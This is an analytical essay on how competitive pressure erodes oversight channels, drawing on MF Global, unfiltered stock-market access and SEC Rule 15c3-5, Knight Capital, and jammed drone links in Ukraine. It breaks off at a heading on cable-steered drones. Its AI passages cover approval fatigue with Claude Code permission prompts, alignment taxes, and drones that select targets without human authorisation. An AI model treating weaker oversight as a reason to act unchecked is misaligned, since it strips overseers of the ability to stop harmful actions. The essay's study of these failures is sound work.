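# When Monitoring and Control Channels Put Their Users at a Disadvantage

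## How a means of oversight can become a disadvantage

People who run fast or dangerous systems usually keep some way of watching and stopping them, such as a cap on the size of a trade, a radio link to a drone, or a permission prompt before a program deletes files. These safeguards prevent harm, but they also take time and money, and an adversary can sometimes get in through them. Giving one up may therefore put someone ahead of those who keep it. Traders, armies, telephone companies and the makers of AI agents have all faced this problem.

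On the night of February 26, 2008, Evan Dooley, a broker in the Memphis office of the futures firm MF Global, began betting heavily on a fall in the price of wheat. He traded for himself, from an account already $3,004 overdrawn, and by the next morning he had lost about $141 million. Kevin Davis, the firm's chief executive, then admitted that MF Global had deliberately disabled the risk controls on its internal terminals because they slowed down brokers who were taking several orders by voice, according to the news report *MF Global sacrificed risk protection for speed, CEO says*. The Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) gives the same reason. In its order *In the Matter of MF Global Inc*, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) instead described a misconfigured position limit that the firm had not tested properly. MF Global settled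 without admitting or denying the findings. Both versions may describe the same gap, since a limit switched off for speed will look misconfigured afterwards, but only the chief executive's version includes a motive. After the loss, the firm put controls on all its internal terminals.

An oversight channel is the link, check, prompt or program through which someone watches, approves or stops what a system does. At MF Global, it was the limit on how many contracts a broker could hold. The operator is whoever runs the overseen system and can keep, weaken or remove the channel. At MF Global, the operator was the firm, not Dooley. Selection against oversight happens when systems with a given oversight channel lose out to systems without it, whether or not anyone intends it.

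Nobody has to be against oversight for this to happen. The economist Armen Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), pictured thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with petrol stations on only one of them. Before long the only people still moving are on that road, and an onlooker may credit them with a foresight they never had. Markets, he argued, pick out firms in much the same way, by realised profit and without regard to motive, and a firm needs only to beat its actual competitors. Suppose that brokers differ by accident in how thoroughly they check orders, and that customers drift to the quickest. The careful brokers shrink, though nobody ever argued for carelessness. (Race models, and a more recent argument about natural selection among AI systems, start from similar premises.)

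This drift can also happen inside a single organisation, without a market. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that workers look for the way that takes least effort, managers press for lower costs, and both pressures move everyday practice toward the edge of what is safe. Backup protections can hide this movement, because when several defences cover the same danger, a breach of one has no visible effect and nobody notices it. Dooley's record fits this account fairly well. A month before the big loss, with about $400 in his account, he made 1,594 round-turn trades in one overnight session and gained about $37,000. His supervisor told him by email that the volume was "out of line", but neither the supervisor nor the branch manager took it any further. The CFTC found that the supervisor had also lent Dooley the money he was trading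 with and was getting it back out of the commissions. However, Rasmussen based his account largely on inquiries into disasters, including the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, and disasters alone don't show how often the same drift ends harmlessly or is corrected.

### What a channel costs, and who penalises it

Latency is the delay that a channel adds before an action can go ahead. High-speed traders count it in millionths of a second. The Chicago Fed estimates that every 100 miles between a trader's server and the exchange adds about a thousandth of a second, so firms pay to put their machines close by. When a program asks permission, the delay lasts until a person responds, which can take much longer. Waiting also takes away part of what customers pay for in an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps on its own. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can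 undermine an agent's main selling point, its autonomy.

Running costs cover staff, computing and upkeep. On the night of Dooley's trades, MF Global had one employee in New York monitoring risk for all its US operations from six to eleven in the evening, and that person missed the trades. Software can do such work more cheaply, but it still costs money. The AI company Anthropic runs an automated check on the actions of Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. The check uses a few extra tokens (the units of text by which AI companies meter usage) every time the agent acts. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would stop charging users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for these extra tokens, which removed one reason for them to switch the check off.

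The attack surface of a system is the set of points at which an adversary can break into it, block it or misuse it. A monitoring or control channel adds to that set, because anything that lets an overseer see or stop a system may let an intruder do the same. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, made this argument in 2000 against building wiretapping into its protocols. It said that the requirement would make the designs considerably more complex, that complexity almost always weakens security even when no wiretap is in use, and that somebody would have to guard the access point.

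Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, drew up a related list for AI in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. An alignment tax is any extra burden of making a model behave as intended, and Leike divided it into lost performance, development expense and time before release. He proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computation the safer model needs to match the original. If it always has to produce two answers and keep the better one to do so, the tax is 100%. His list omits attack surface, which makes sense for a training method because an outsider cannot jam it, but attack surface is a large part of the trouble with live links and monitoring software.

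Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch suppliers. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He noted that this was only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. He added that even a monopolist has an incentive to avoid the tax, because a weaker or later product earns less.

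Customers do some of this selecting. Rival firms can also do it, simply by advertising. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) found that some brokers boast of how quickly they can check an order, and the risk is that others will loosen their checks to keep up. An enemy can select by jamming the radio band, so that only drones that can do without a pilot's signal get through. Engineers who write standards select before any product exists, because a channel they leave out of a protocol is missing from everything built on it. These parties care about different drawbacks. A customer minds the wait and the price but may never think about attack surface, which is what matters most to an enemy.

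### When and where a check acts

An inline check is one that an action must pass before it takes effect. One example is a broker's computer that rejects oversized orders. Another is a human in the loop, where an action waits until a person approves it. (Many writers use that phrase more loosely, for anyone who gives a system feedback or labels its data.) Inline checks can prevent harm, but they are also the source of latency.

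After-the-fact review adds no delay. It cannot prevent the action under review, but a quick reviewer may stop the next one. How much this helps depends on how fast the harm builds up. MF Global's risk staff noticed Dooley's position at about 10:40 in the morning and had cut off his access by 11:18, but by then he had closed most of it himself. The Chicago Fed describes a more extreme case from 2003, in which an employee at a US trading firm switched on an algorithm he had nothing to do with. The firm became insolvent in 16 seconds and took 47 minutes to find out.

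Local enforcement means setting limits in advance and applying them inside the system itself, without a live link. A trading firm can store a maximum position on its own server. A programmer can run a coding agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where the agent's tools cannot reach anything important. An enemy has no link to jam and nobody has to wait for an answer, but the limits cover only what someone thought of beforehand. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring. A check can be both local and inline, because "local" describes where it acts and "inline" describes when. A preset limit on a server is both, since orders must pass it. This combination is attractive because a check that runs on the same machine as the action usually takes far less time than asking a person.

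### Four outcomes

An operator under pressure may remove the channel, as MF Global's chief executive said his firm had done. The operator may instead harden it, for example by encrypting a link or making it more difficult to jam, and continue to bear the burden of using it. The operator may also replace it with another kind of check. The last possibility is that the operator keeps the channel but it is no longer effective. Outsiders are most likely to miss this outcome because the prompt still appears and someone still clicks on it.

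Oversight usually becomes a disadvantage through approval fatigue, in which a person who must approve many mostly harmless requests becomes less attentive. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an automated system also erodes the skills that oversight needs, since people who seldom do the work themselves forget how to judge it. This is a position paper, and much of its support comes from older automation and users' own reports. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than people can review them, and warns that this condition can exist long before a failure reveals it.

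Users of Anthropic's Claude Code approved 97% of its permission prompts, which proves little alone because most requests are presumably harmless. So the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company has since replaced the prompts with that check as the default for many users. Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the study, and the testers had little of their own to lose in the test environment. People guarding their own files might do better, but they seem very unlikely to close a gap that large.

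### A break-even condition

Whether to keep a channel comes down, for the operator, to a comparison of costs. The condition below is this text's own illustration and its numbers are invented. An operator gains by keeping the channel when

s · p · r · H > c + d + a

Here p is the chance that an action is harmful, r is the share of harmful actions that the channel catches, H is the monetary cost of one harmful action, and s is the share of that cost the operator bears. The right-hand side is the sum of the costs per action of running the channel (c), delay (d) and exposure to attack (a).

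Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.001), the channel catches 90% of harmful actions (r = 0.9), and each one does $10,000 of damage. The channel then prevents $9 of harm per action on average. If running it costs $0.50, delay $2 and exposure $1, the total is $3.50. An operator who bears all the harm comes out $5.50 ahead and keeps the channel. An operator who bears 30% of the harm gets only $2.70 of benefit for the same $3.50 and drops it. Dropping it saves the operator $0.80 per action but costs everyone else $6.30, a net loss to society of $5.50. Halving the cost of delay would lower the total to $2.50, and the operator who bears 30% would then keep the channel without any change in the operator's motives or the law.

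American negligence law contains a similar comparison. In a 1947 case about a barge that had drifted from its pier, Judge Learned Hand weighed the burden of a precaution against the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. His test includes the whole loss, whoever suffers it. An operator deciding alone counts only the share s of it, and liability and fines raise that share.

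An operator with a high s may still go without a working control. Dooley could not pay his losses, so MF Global paid the clearinghouse in full, and the CFTC (2009) added a $10 million penalty for this and three other failures of supervision. The firm bore practically all of the direct loss, yet it had gone without a working limit. One likely reason is that operators see the delay every day but have to guess p from experience. If one action in a thousand is harmful, an operator has a 90% chance of seeing no harmful actions in the first hundred and a 37% chance of seeing none in the first thousand.

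The value of r can also fall so low that the channel is not worth having for anybody. With the 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment, the benefit in the invented example drops to $1.36 per action, against costs of $3.50. Even an operator who bore all the harm would be right to look for something better. The complement of r is the miss rate, the share of harmful actions that a check lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that a check blocks, and its cost belongs mostly in d. When harm is rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. At a rate of 1%, the channel in the example would block about eleven harmless actions for every harmful one it caught, and a person who had to sort through them would soon expect the next blocked action to be harmless too.

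The formula simplifies by treating each cost as a fixed sum. Some of the exposure cost may fall on outsiders, as when an intruder uses a wiretap port to listen to a telephone company's customers, and the operator then undercounts a as well as H. The delay cost depends on whether competitors face the same delay. A broker who is alone in checking every order loses trades as a result. When an exchange runs the same check on its own server, it slows all its traders equally, as the Chicago Fed observed, so none of them loses a place in the queue.

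## Stock orders sent without risk checks

In the late 2000s, some US stockbrokers ran risk checks on each order before it reached an exchange, which slowed their clients' trading. Others let clients skip the checks, so traders who wanted speed could choose those brokers. By late 2009, unchecked orders made up an estimated 38% of daily trading in the US stock market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the market, then required all brokers to run the checks.

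### Trading under a broker's name

Only registered broker-dealers, firms licensed to trade securities for clients or for themselves, can join a US stock exchange. A hedge fund that wants its own computers to trade there usually sends its orders under a member's market participant identifier, the code that identifies the member on each order. A broker that lets a fund use its code earns fees from the trading and is legally responsible for every order the fund sends.

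With direct market access, the fund's orders pass through the broker's computers on their way to the exchange. With sponsored access, they bypass those computers but may still go through a check elsewhere, such as on an outside vendor's machine. Unfiltered or "naked" access is sponsored access with no check before orders reach the exchange. In the release adopting its rule, the SEC (2010) pointed out that a broker offering unfiltered access might not know what clients were doing under the broker's code and would have no way to stop them.

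Clients wanted sponsored access mainly for speed, but it also saved them money. Exchanges charge lower fees to members that trade more, so several clients sharing one code can reach a discount that none of them would get alone.

A pre-trade risk check runs several tests inline. A price test compares the order's price with the current quotation to catch slips such as typing 2,000 shares at $2 as 2 shares at $2,000. A size test rejects implausibly large orders. A credit test adds the new order to the client's existing exposure and rejects it if the total would exceed the broker's limit. Other tests look for accidental duplicates and for stocks the client isn't allowed to trade.

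The credit test is harder to apply because it needs a running total, and the client may be trading in several places at once. The SEC described a workaround in which a broker that limits a client to $1 million across five exchanges can set a fixed limit of $200,000 at each. The check at each exchange then doesn't have to wait for data from the others, but a client who reaches the limit on one exchange cannot transfer unused credit from the other four.

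### What the checks cost in time

The consultancy behind the 38% estimate also measured the delay. Aite Group's *Land of Sponsored Access* (2009) came out on December 14 of that year, and its managing partner Sang Lee summarised the results in an article. Lee, in *Land of Sponsored Access*, gave these typical delays:

| Route to the exchange | Delay |
|---|---|
| Through the broker's own systems | 4–8 milliseconds |
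| Sponsored and checked, from a server beside the exchange | 550–750 microseconds |
| Sponsored and unchecked | 250–350 microseconds |

Lee estimated that a typical set of checks takes about 125 microseconds (millionths of a second) and a single check takes five to ten, which implies about 12 to 25 checks per order.

Most of the delay on the slowest route therefore had little to do with checking. A client who moved from the broker's own systems to a checked server beside the exchange saved more than three milliseconds. Dropping the checks as well saved another 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds, and even that is more than the 0.125 milliseconds that Lee attributed to the checks themselves. The remainder presumably came from the extra equipment on the checked route. (The figures don't fit together perfectly. Lee's average for network connections alone is 450 microseconds, longer than the whole journey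 of an unchecked order, so the averages probably mix different set-ups.)

When two traders react to the same news, the one whose order arrives first gets the trade and the other may get nothing, even if the gap is only an eighth of a millisecond. An unchecked order took about half as long as a checked one, so it would usually arrive first.

### Why brokers with checks lost ground

According to Aite figures that Spicer reported for Reuters in *"Naked access" now 38 pct of U.S. trading*, unfiltered access grew from 9% of US share volume in 2005 to 38% in 2009, while checked sponsored access grew only slightly. Together, the two kinds of sponsored access made up half of all volume, so the checked kind accounted for about 12%. Wedbush Morgan and Penson Financial offered unfiltered access, while JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs insisted on checks.

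Brokers that checked orders were at a disadvantage on price as well as speed. Lee noted that they often had to charge more, and their supporters complained that rivals were selling unfiltered access, bundled with trade settlement, at a fraction of the cost. Some brokers had refused to offer unfiltered access because they thought it was dangerous. The SEC warned that without a rule these brokers could be "compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it anyway.

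This is a clear case of selection against oversight, though Aite's numbers show that careful brokers missed out on growth rather than went out of business. The 38% is also rough, since Aite based it on information from venues, brokers, vendors and trading firms, and on its own estimates. Lime Brokerage, which wanted compulsory checks, gave the SEC a range of 10% to 38%. A Nasdaq executive said in early 2009 that sponsored access of every kind might exceed 15% of that exchange's volume, far below Aite's figure of half for the whole market. The true share could have been well under 38%, but even at 10%, the low end of Lime's range, the SEC would have had reason to worry.

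### The case for unfiltered access

Defenders of unfiltered access still supported market oversight. As Lee described their position, the broker investigated a client's technology and finances before letting it trade, and the client then ran its own pre-trade checks within limits the broker had set. Exchanges watched the trading, and the broker received a "drop copy", a duplicate report of each completed trade, so that it could step in if something looked wrong. Defenders also said that sponsored access helped smaller firms compete with big brokers, which traded enough to get volume discounts on their own.

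They had a good point about false alarms. Some high-speed strategies place huge numbers of orders and cancel nearly all of them. A credit test that assumes every order will be executed can block a client who has bought almost nothing. The SEC partly accepted this argument. Its rule counts orders when they are entered, but lets the broker discount them based on how likely they are to be executed, if it keeps checking that its estimates are accurate.

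Leaving the checks to the client is harder to defend, even though many of these firms ran sophisticated systems and were risking their own money. A client can lose more than it has, and the broker then has to cover the rest, as MF Global did for Evan Dooley. In the break-even condition, the client's share of the harm is limited to what it can pay, so a client with little capital has less reason to accept a delay.

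The drop copy is only after-the-fact review, and the SEC gave an example of how much can go wrong before anybody reacts. Automated systems could already send more than 1,000 orders a second. Suppose that a faulty program repeats an order for 300 shares at $20, worth $6,000, and that nobody notices for two minutes:

1,000 orders per second × 120 seconds = 120,000 orders

120,000 orders × $6,000 = $720 million

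A $1 million credit limit, checked before each order, would stop the same program at its 167th order, about a sixth of a second after it started. If a very alert employee cut the connection after ten seconds, the program would already have sent $60 million of orders. No plausible improvement in human reaction time would make an employee as fast as the credit limit. These sums are the value of the orders, not the loss, which would depend on how many were filled and at what price the broker could undo the trades.

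The real accidents the SEC cited were smaller, and most don't show what effect unfiltered access had. Erroneous orders from one firm sent Google's shares down as much as 93% in September 2008, and mistaken trades pushed the chip designer Rambus down about 35% in January 2010. The SEC did not say that either firm behind these errors had unfiltered access. The SEC's most relevant example was Southwest Securities, which announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss in 2009 after a smaller broker trading through it went far past its credit limit. The case for a rule therefore rested mostly on what could happen. An executive at the bank Nomura, which did not offer unfiltered access, told reporters that a disaster was a remote possibility, but that people still lock their doors when they trust the neighbours.

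### Rule 15c3-5

The SEC proposed its Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in January 2010 and adopted it that November. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the agency, had said that unfiltered access was like lending car keys to a friend with no licence. The brokerage Themis Trading later quoted her remark on its blog.

The rule requires a broker to apply automated price, size and credit limits before an order reaches the market, whether the order is a client's or the broker's own. It covers exchanges and alternative trading systems, which are private venues that match buyers and sellers outside exchanges. A client therefore can't avoid the checks by changing brokers or trading venues.

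The controls must also be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may buy its checking software from a vendor or use a tool that an exchange provides, but only the broker may adjust the limits. It may not rely on technology that the client built or maintains, because the SEC did not want clients to police themselves. An exception covers certain legal checks that need knowledge of the final customer, such as whether an investment suits that person. The broker may hand those to another registered broker closer to the customer. The broker must review its whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies.

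Wedbush, one of the firms that sold unfiltered access, told the SEC that certain checks should apply to all orders, because this would remove the difference in speed between checked and unchecked orders and encourage firms to use the checks. The argument was sound, though Wedbush may have been defending itself against a rule aimed only at its own business. Wedbush's position suggests that even a seller of unfiltered access could accept checks if its competitors had to run them too. Nasdaq had won approval for a similar rule in January 2010, then postponed it until 360 days after approval. It may have been waiting for the SEC, but the only exchange to require checks also risks losing orders to its rivals.

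### Objections about cost and delay

Nearly all of the 47 comment letters supported the general aim, but many disputed how much it would cost. The SEC estimated that the average broker would spend about $51,000 on technology at the start and $47,300 a year after that. Commenters gave figures between $500,000 and more than $2 million a year. Averaging explains part of the gap, because the SEC assumed that 95% of the 1,375 affected brokers already had most of what they needed and that the rest would have to build a system from nothing. But even for a broker starting from nothing, the SEC estimated only about $270,000, so the two sides also disagreed about the cost of the work itself. The SEC accepted that some firms would pay what the commenters said, but did not change its averages.

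An American Bar Association committee predicted that delay from the checks would lead some algorithmic trading firms to register as brokers themselves to keep their strategies working. These firms would still face the checks, since the rule covers a broker's own trading, but they could run them on their own equipment rather than route orders through another broker's. Other commenters expected the number of brokers to fall, because small firms would lose the speed and pooled discounts that sponsored access had given them. The SEC called both forecasts speculative, suggested that they might cancel out, and left its estimate of 1,375 brokers unchanged.

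Several people also worried about unequal treatment. Adam Afshar, who ran an automated investment firm, said the rule could create "a two-tier market" in which brokers trade fast and their customers trade slowly, according to Markets Media's *market access rule debated*. Letting clients supply the checking software would have reduced that risk, but the SEC refused because clients could then have designed their own supervision. The SEC acknowledged that small brokers might merge or lose business, but judged that protecting the market justified those effects.

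The main part of the rule took effect on July 14, 2011. In a trade blog post that day, *Not Much Ado About …*, A-Team Insight remarked on the lack of fanfare and concluded that most firms had found some way to comply. The SEC had postponed some requirements until the end of November.

*Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) found that shares became easier and cheaper to trade after the November change, when brokers had to start checking client orders against credit and capital limits. Some commenters had predicted that slower orders would have the opposite effect. The checks did add delay, and they drove some speed-dependent strategies out of the market.

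In their explanation, some firms post standing offers to buy and sell, and these offers are briefly out of date when news breaks. A fast trader can take them before the firm changes them, and the firm makes up for these losses by giving everyone slightly worse prices. If the fast trader arrives a little later, the firm has time to update its offers, loses less, and can offer better prices. Competition led the firms to pass the whole saving on to the investors who trade against those offers.

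The comparison is around a single date, so other changes at the time may have affected the estimated size of the effect. If the explanation is right, though, part of the delay that traders complained about was not a loss to the market as a whole. A trader who skipped the check gained a few hundred microseconds, and whoever was on the other side of the trade lost as a result. The break-even condition includes the full delay because it describes the trader's own decision, but a regulator adding up everyone's gains and losses would count much less of it.

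### How the checks got faster

Brokers can now run their checks on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular job. Each order passes through circuits dedicated to the checks, so it doesn't have to wait for a general-purpose processor to run a program. Vendors advertise checks that take tens of nanoseconds (billionths of a second). A set of checks that took 50 nanoseconds would take 1/2,500 of the average time that Aite reported in 2009.

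The nanosecond figures are vendors' claims, while Aite's was an industry average, so they are not directly comparable. Vendors can choose which tests to run and where to start and stop timing. A fixed limit on order size is also much easier to build into a circuit than a credit total that must be updated as trades happen on several exchanges. Even so, the advertised improvement is so large that only an enormous exaggeration could account for all of it.

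The SEC's rule probably didn't create the demand for speed, but it gave engineers a reason to work on faster checks. Traders were already paying for speed, and the technology firm FTEN was calling for real-time pre-trade checks before the SEC proposed anything. But while unfiltered access was available, a client could save the whole 125 microseconds by dropping the checks, without any new technology. Aite's figures suggest that many clients did so, since unfiltered access quadrupled its share in four years while checked access barely grew. Once the SEC had removed that option, a faster check was one of the few ways left to save the time.

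Europe did not allow unfiltered access, but in 2009 Aite forecast that sponsored access with risk checks would grow from about 12% of European trading to 40% by the end of 2012. The forecast offers a little support for the idea that demand for sponsored access would survive without the unfiltered version.

### Knight Capital

The broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, because of a fault in its own software. The rule was fully in force by then, and Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The account below follows the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

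Knight used a program called SMARS to split each customer order into smaller ones and send them to the market. SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

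In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on August 1. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

From about 8:00 on the morning of August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began filling customer orders. Because it had no working counter, it kept filling them after they were complete. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers. This made the problem worse because the old Power Peg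 code then ran on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short another $3.15 billion.

Knight ran its pre-trade checks before orders reached SMARS, and nothing was wrong with any of the 212 orders at that point. The fault came afterwards, and Knight had no adequate check between SMARS and the market. Comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would have exposed the problem. One price limit did apply inside SMARS, but it did not cover orders like these, which had arrived before the market opened and were meant for the day's first auction.

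The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a limit of $2 million. At an even pace, the position would have passed that limit in about a second. The limit was not connected to any system that could stop an order. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing soon after the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where it was coming from.

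Knight had missed all this in its reviews. Before the rule took effect, its compliance staff listed the firm's controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that Knight complied. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data to make live quotes. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC attributed this wording to a drafting error.

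The SEC did not find that Knight had omitted the check to save time, so the case is a poor example of selection against oversight and a better one of an operator keeping a channel that no longer works. The rule had removed the competitive reason for going without checks, but a broker could still put them in the wrong place and believe that it complied. Knight also bore the trading loss itself, as MF Global had.

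Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost, so it gives a broker in Knight's position little additional reason to have good controls. The SEC's order probably did more by stating that checks must cover the last step before the market, and by requiring Knight to hire an outside consultant to examine its software and controls.

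### The rule in 2025 and 2026

Unfiltered access is still effectively prohibited, according to *Market Access* by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. FINRA gave the rule its own topic in its 2025 oversight report, and market access is again a priority in the 2026 edition, according to ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*.

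The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (June 2026) proposes abolishing the trade-through rule and amending Rule 15c3-5 as part of that change. The trade-through rule is meant to stop a venue from filling an order at a worse price than another venue is displaying. Exchanges comply partly by having brokers forward orders to the venue with the better price, and Rule 15c3-5 exempts those brokers from most of its checks because the orders have just been through them. As adopted in 2010, Rule 15c3-5 mentions the trade-through rule only in that exemption, and the SEC describes its changes to related rules as conforming ones, so the amendment should leave the main requirement to check orders unchanged.

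## Attack drones and the jammed radio link

Brokers dropped their risk checks to save a fraction of a millisecond. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, a drone pilot's oversight channel is a radio link, which adds very little delay. Its main drawback is that the enemy can jam it, which makes a drone that depends on its pilot useless. Both sides have looked for ways to protect the link and have worked on drones that can finish an attack without it. Some Ukrainian units now steer most of their drones through a cable, which keeps the pilot in charge. Some of the drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities appear to finish their flight without a pilot.

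### Flying by radio

Most of the small attack drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones. A camera on the drone sends live video to the pilot, who steers by sending commands back. Many carry an explosive and destroy themselves on impact. The pilot therefore has the last chance to call off an attack, for instance if the people on the screen turn out to be civilians.

A drone's receiver has to pick out the pilot's signal from everything else on the same frequency, so a jammer can block the pilot's commands by transmitting a strong enough signal on that frequency. The jammer usually has the advantage of being closer to the drone. In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so if the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 1 kilometre away, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times as strong. An attacking drone flies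 away from its pilot and toward the people who want to jam it, so the jammer's advantage grows as the drone nears its target.

Jammers can also drown out satellite navigation signals such as GPS, which are very weak by the time they reach the ground. A pilot who still has video can then steer by roads and rivers. If the radio link is lost instead, the drone may still have an exact GPS position, but nobody can see what is in front of it or tell it to turn away.

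The link can also endanger the pilot, because an enemy can trace a radio transmission to its source. Pilots have become targets. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs machine operational realities from Ukraine's frontline*, Russia's elite drone unit, Rubicon, has been attacking Ukrainian forces well behind the front since 2024, and one brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. It is unclear how many of them Rubicon found through their radio signals.

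The pilot uses the same radio link to steer the drone and to exercise judgment. An army may replace the link only because jamming makes steering unreliable, and lose the pilot's judgment as a side effect.

### Navigating, homing and choosing a target

News reports use "autonomous" for three abilities that raise very different concerns. One is navigating without a link to a place that a person has set. *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (Laichter, 2026) describes Ukrainian researchers examining a navigation aid from a Russian Geran, the long-range attack drone that Ukrainians usually call a Shahed after the Iranian original. The device helps the drone track its position without satellites but does not help choose the target.

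The pilot marks a vehicle on the video, and the homing software then follows the vehicle's image until impact, even if jamming cuts the link in the last few hundred metres. A person still makes the decision to attack, but if a bus pulls up beside the vehicle after the link fails, the pilot can't call off the attack.

In target choice, the software selects which object to attack. Even this is not entirely new. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) points out that some long-range anti-ship missiles can pick a particular vessel from a group, within narrow limits that people set in advance. It treats separately the systems that become autonomous only when they lose contact with their operators. An enemy who jams the link to such a system determines when it takes over, possibly at a moment no commander would have chosen.

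### What better steering gained

The case for letting drones steer themselves rests partly on a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American makers of defence technology. Bondar reports that autonomous navigation, including the final approach to the target, raised the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Units could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

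These two results roughly agree. If each drone has the same independent chance h of hitting, an attacker needs 1/h drones on average for one hit. That comes to 5 to 10 drones at the old rates and about 1.3 to 1.4 at the new ones. (Bondar also writes that strikes became three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits only the top of the old range. From 10%, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold.)

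A commander who wants to be fairly sure of a hit gains even more. A 90% chance of at least one hit takes 15 drones if each has a 15% chance of hitting, but only two if each has a 75% chance. In practice 15 might not be enough, because a jammer beside the target can stop every drone that comes near it.

Bondar found that people were still deciding whether to attack. Operators could override the software, and the Ukrainian officials she interviewed wanted to keep human input for this decision even as they automated the rest. Her figures are therefore good evidence that steering by hand over a radio link made drones less likely to succeed, but not that human judgment did, since people also made the decision to attack for the successful drones.

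The figures also do not separate two possible causes of the gain. Software can keep flying when jamming cuts the link, and it can fly better than a poorly trained pilot. Bondar reports that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, where they had once needed extensive flight time.

Suppose a drone hits its target only if its link survives and the pilot then makes a good final approach. To use invented numbers, a hit rate of 15% could mean that half the drones keep their link and pilots hit with 30% of those, or that a fifth keep their link and pilots hit with 75% of those. An unjammable link would raise the hit rate to 30% in the first case and 75% in the second. In the second case, an army could get nearly all of the benefit by protecting the link, so it would not need to give the software more control.

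There are other reasons to be careful with the numbers. Some of the people Bondar interviewed were manufacturers with products to sell. She described the precision as "not very high", and Ukrainian forces accepted a strike within a "reasonable radius". Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year, so units may have saved the AI-enhanced ones for suitable targets. Still, these biases would have to be very large to account for a fivefold improvement, so self-steering drones probably did much better where the software worked.

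### Where the software fell short

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), another Washington think tank, was more doubtful about how often it worked. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither army had used AI drones at scale by early June 2025. ISW cites Bondar's study for this point but gives much more attention to failures than Bondar does. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

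In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested homing drones for almost two years called the technology "raw". The drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres. Bondar had reported an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. Both accounts could be accurate if they describe different cameras and drones. In that case, her hit rates may reflect the better equipment and be a poor guide to what an ordinary unit could expect.

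The position of the jammers mattered too. The head of another Ukrainian drone company said in 2024 that Russia was placing them along the front line instead of near likely targets, which made it hard to keep contact with a drone after launch. Homing software helps little in that case, because the pilot has to find a target before the drone can follow it. If jamming cuts the link early in the flight, designers have to give the drone either a better link or the ability to find a target by itself.

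ISW described a more autonomous Russian drone that reportedly detected and selected targets and did not need an operator to authorise the strike. Russia was already launching 30 to 50 of them a day, in test groups of two to six. For most purposes, however, both armies had turned to a simpler way around the jamming.

### Keeping the pilot on a cable

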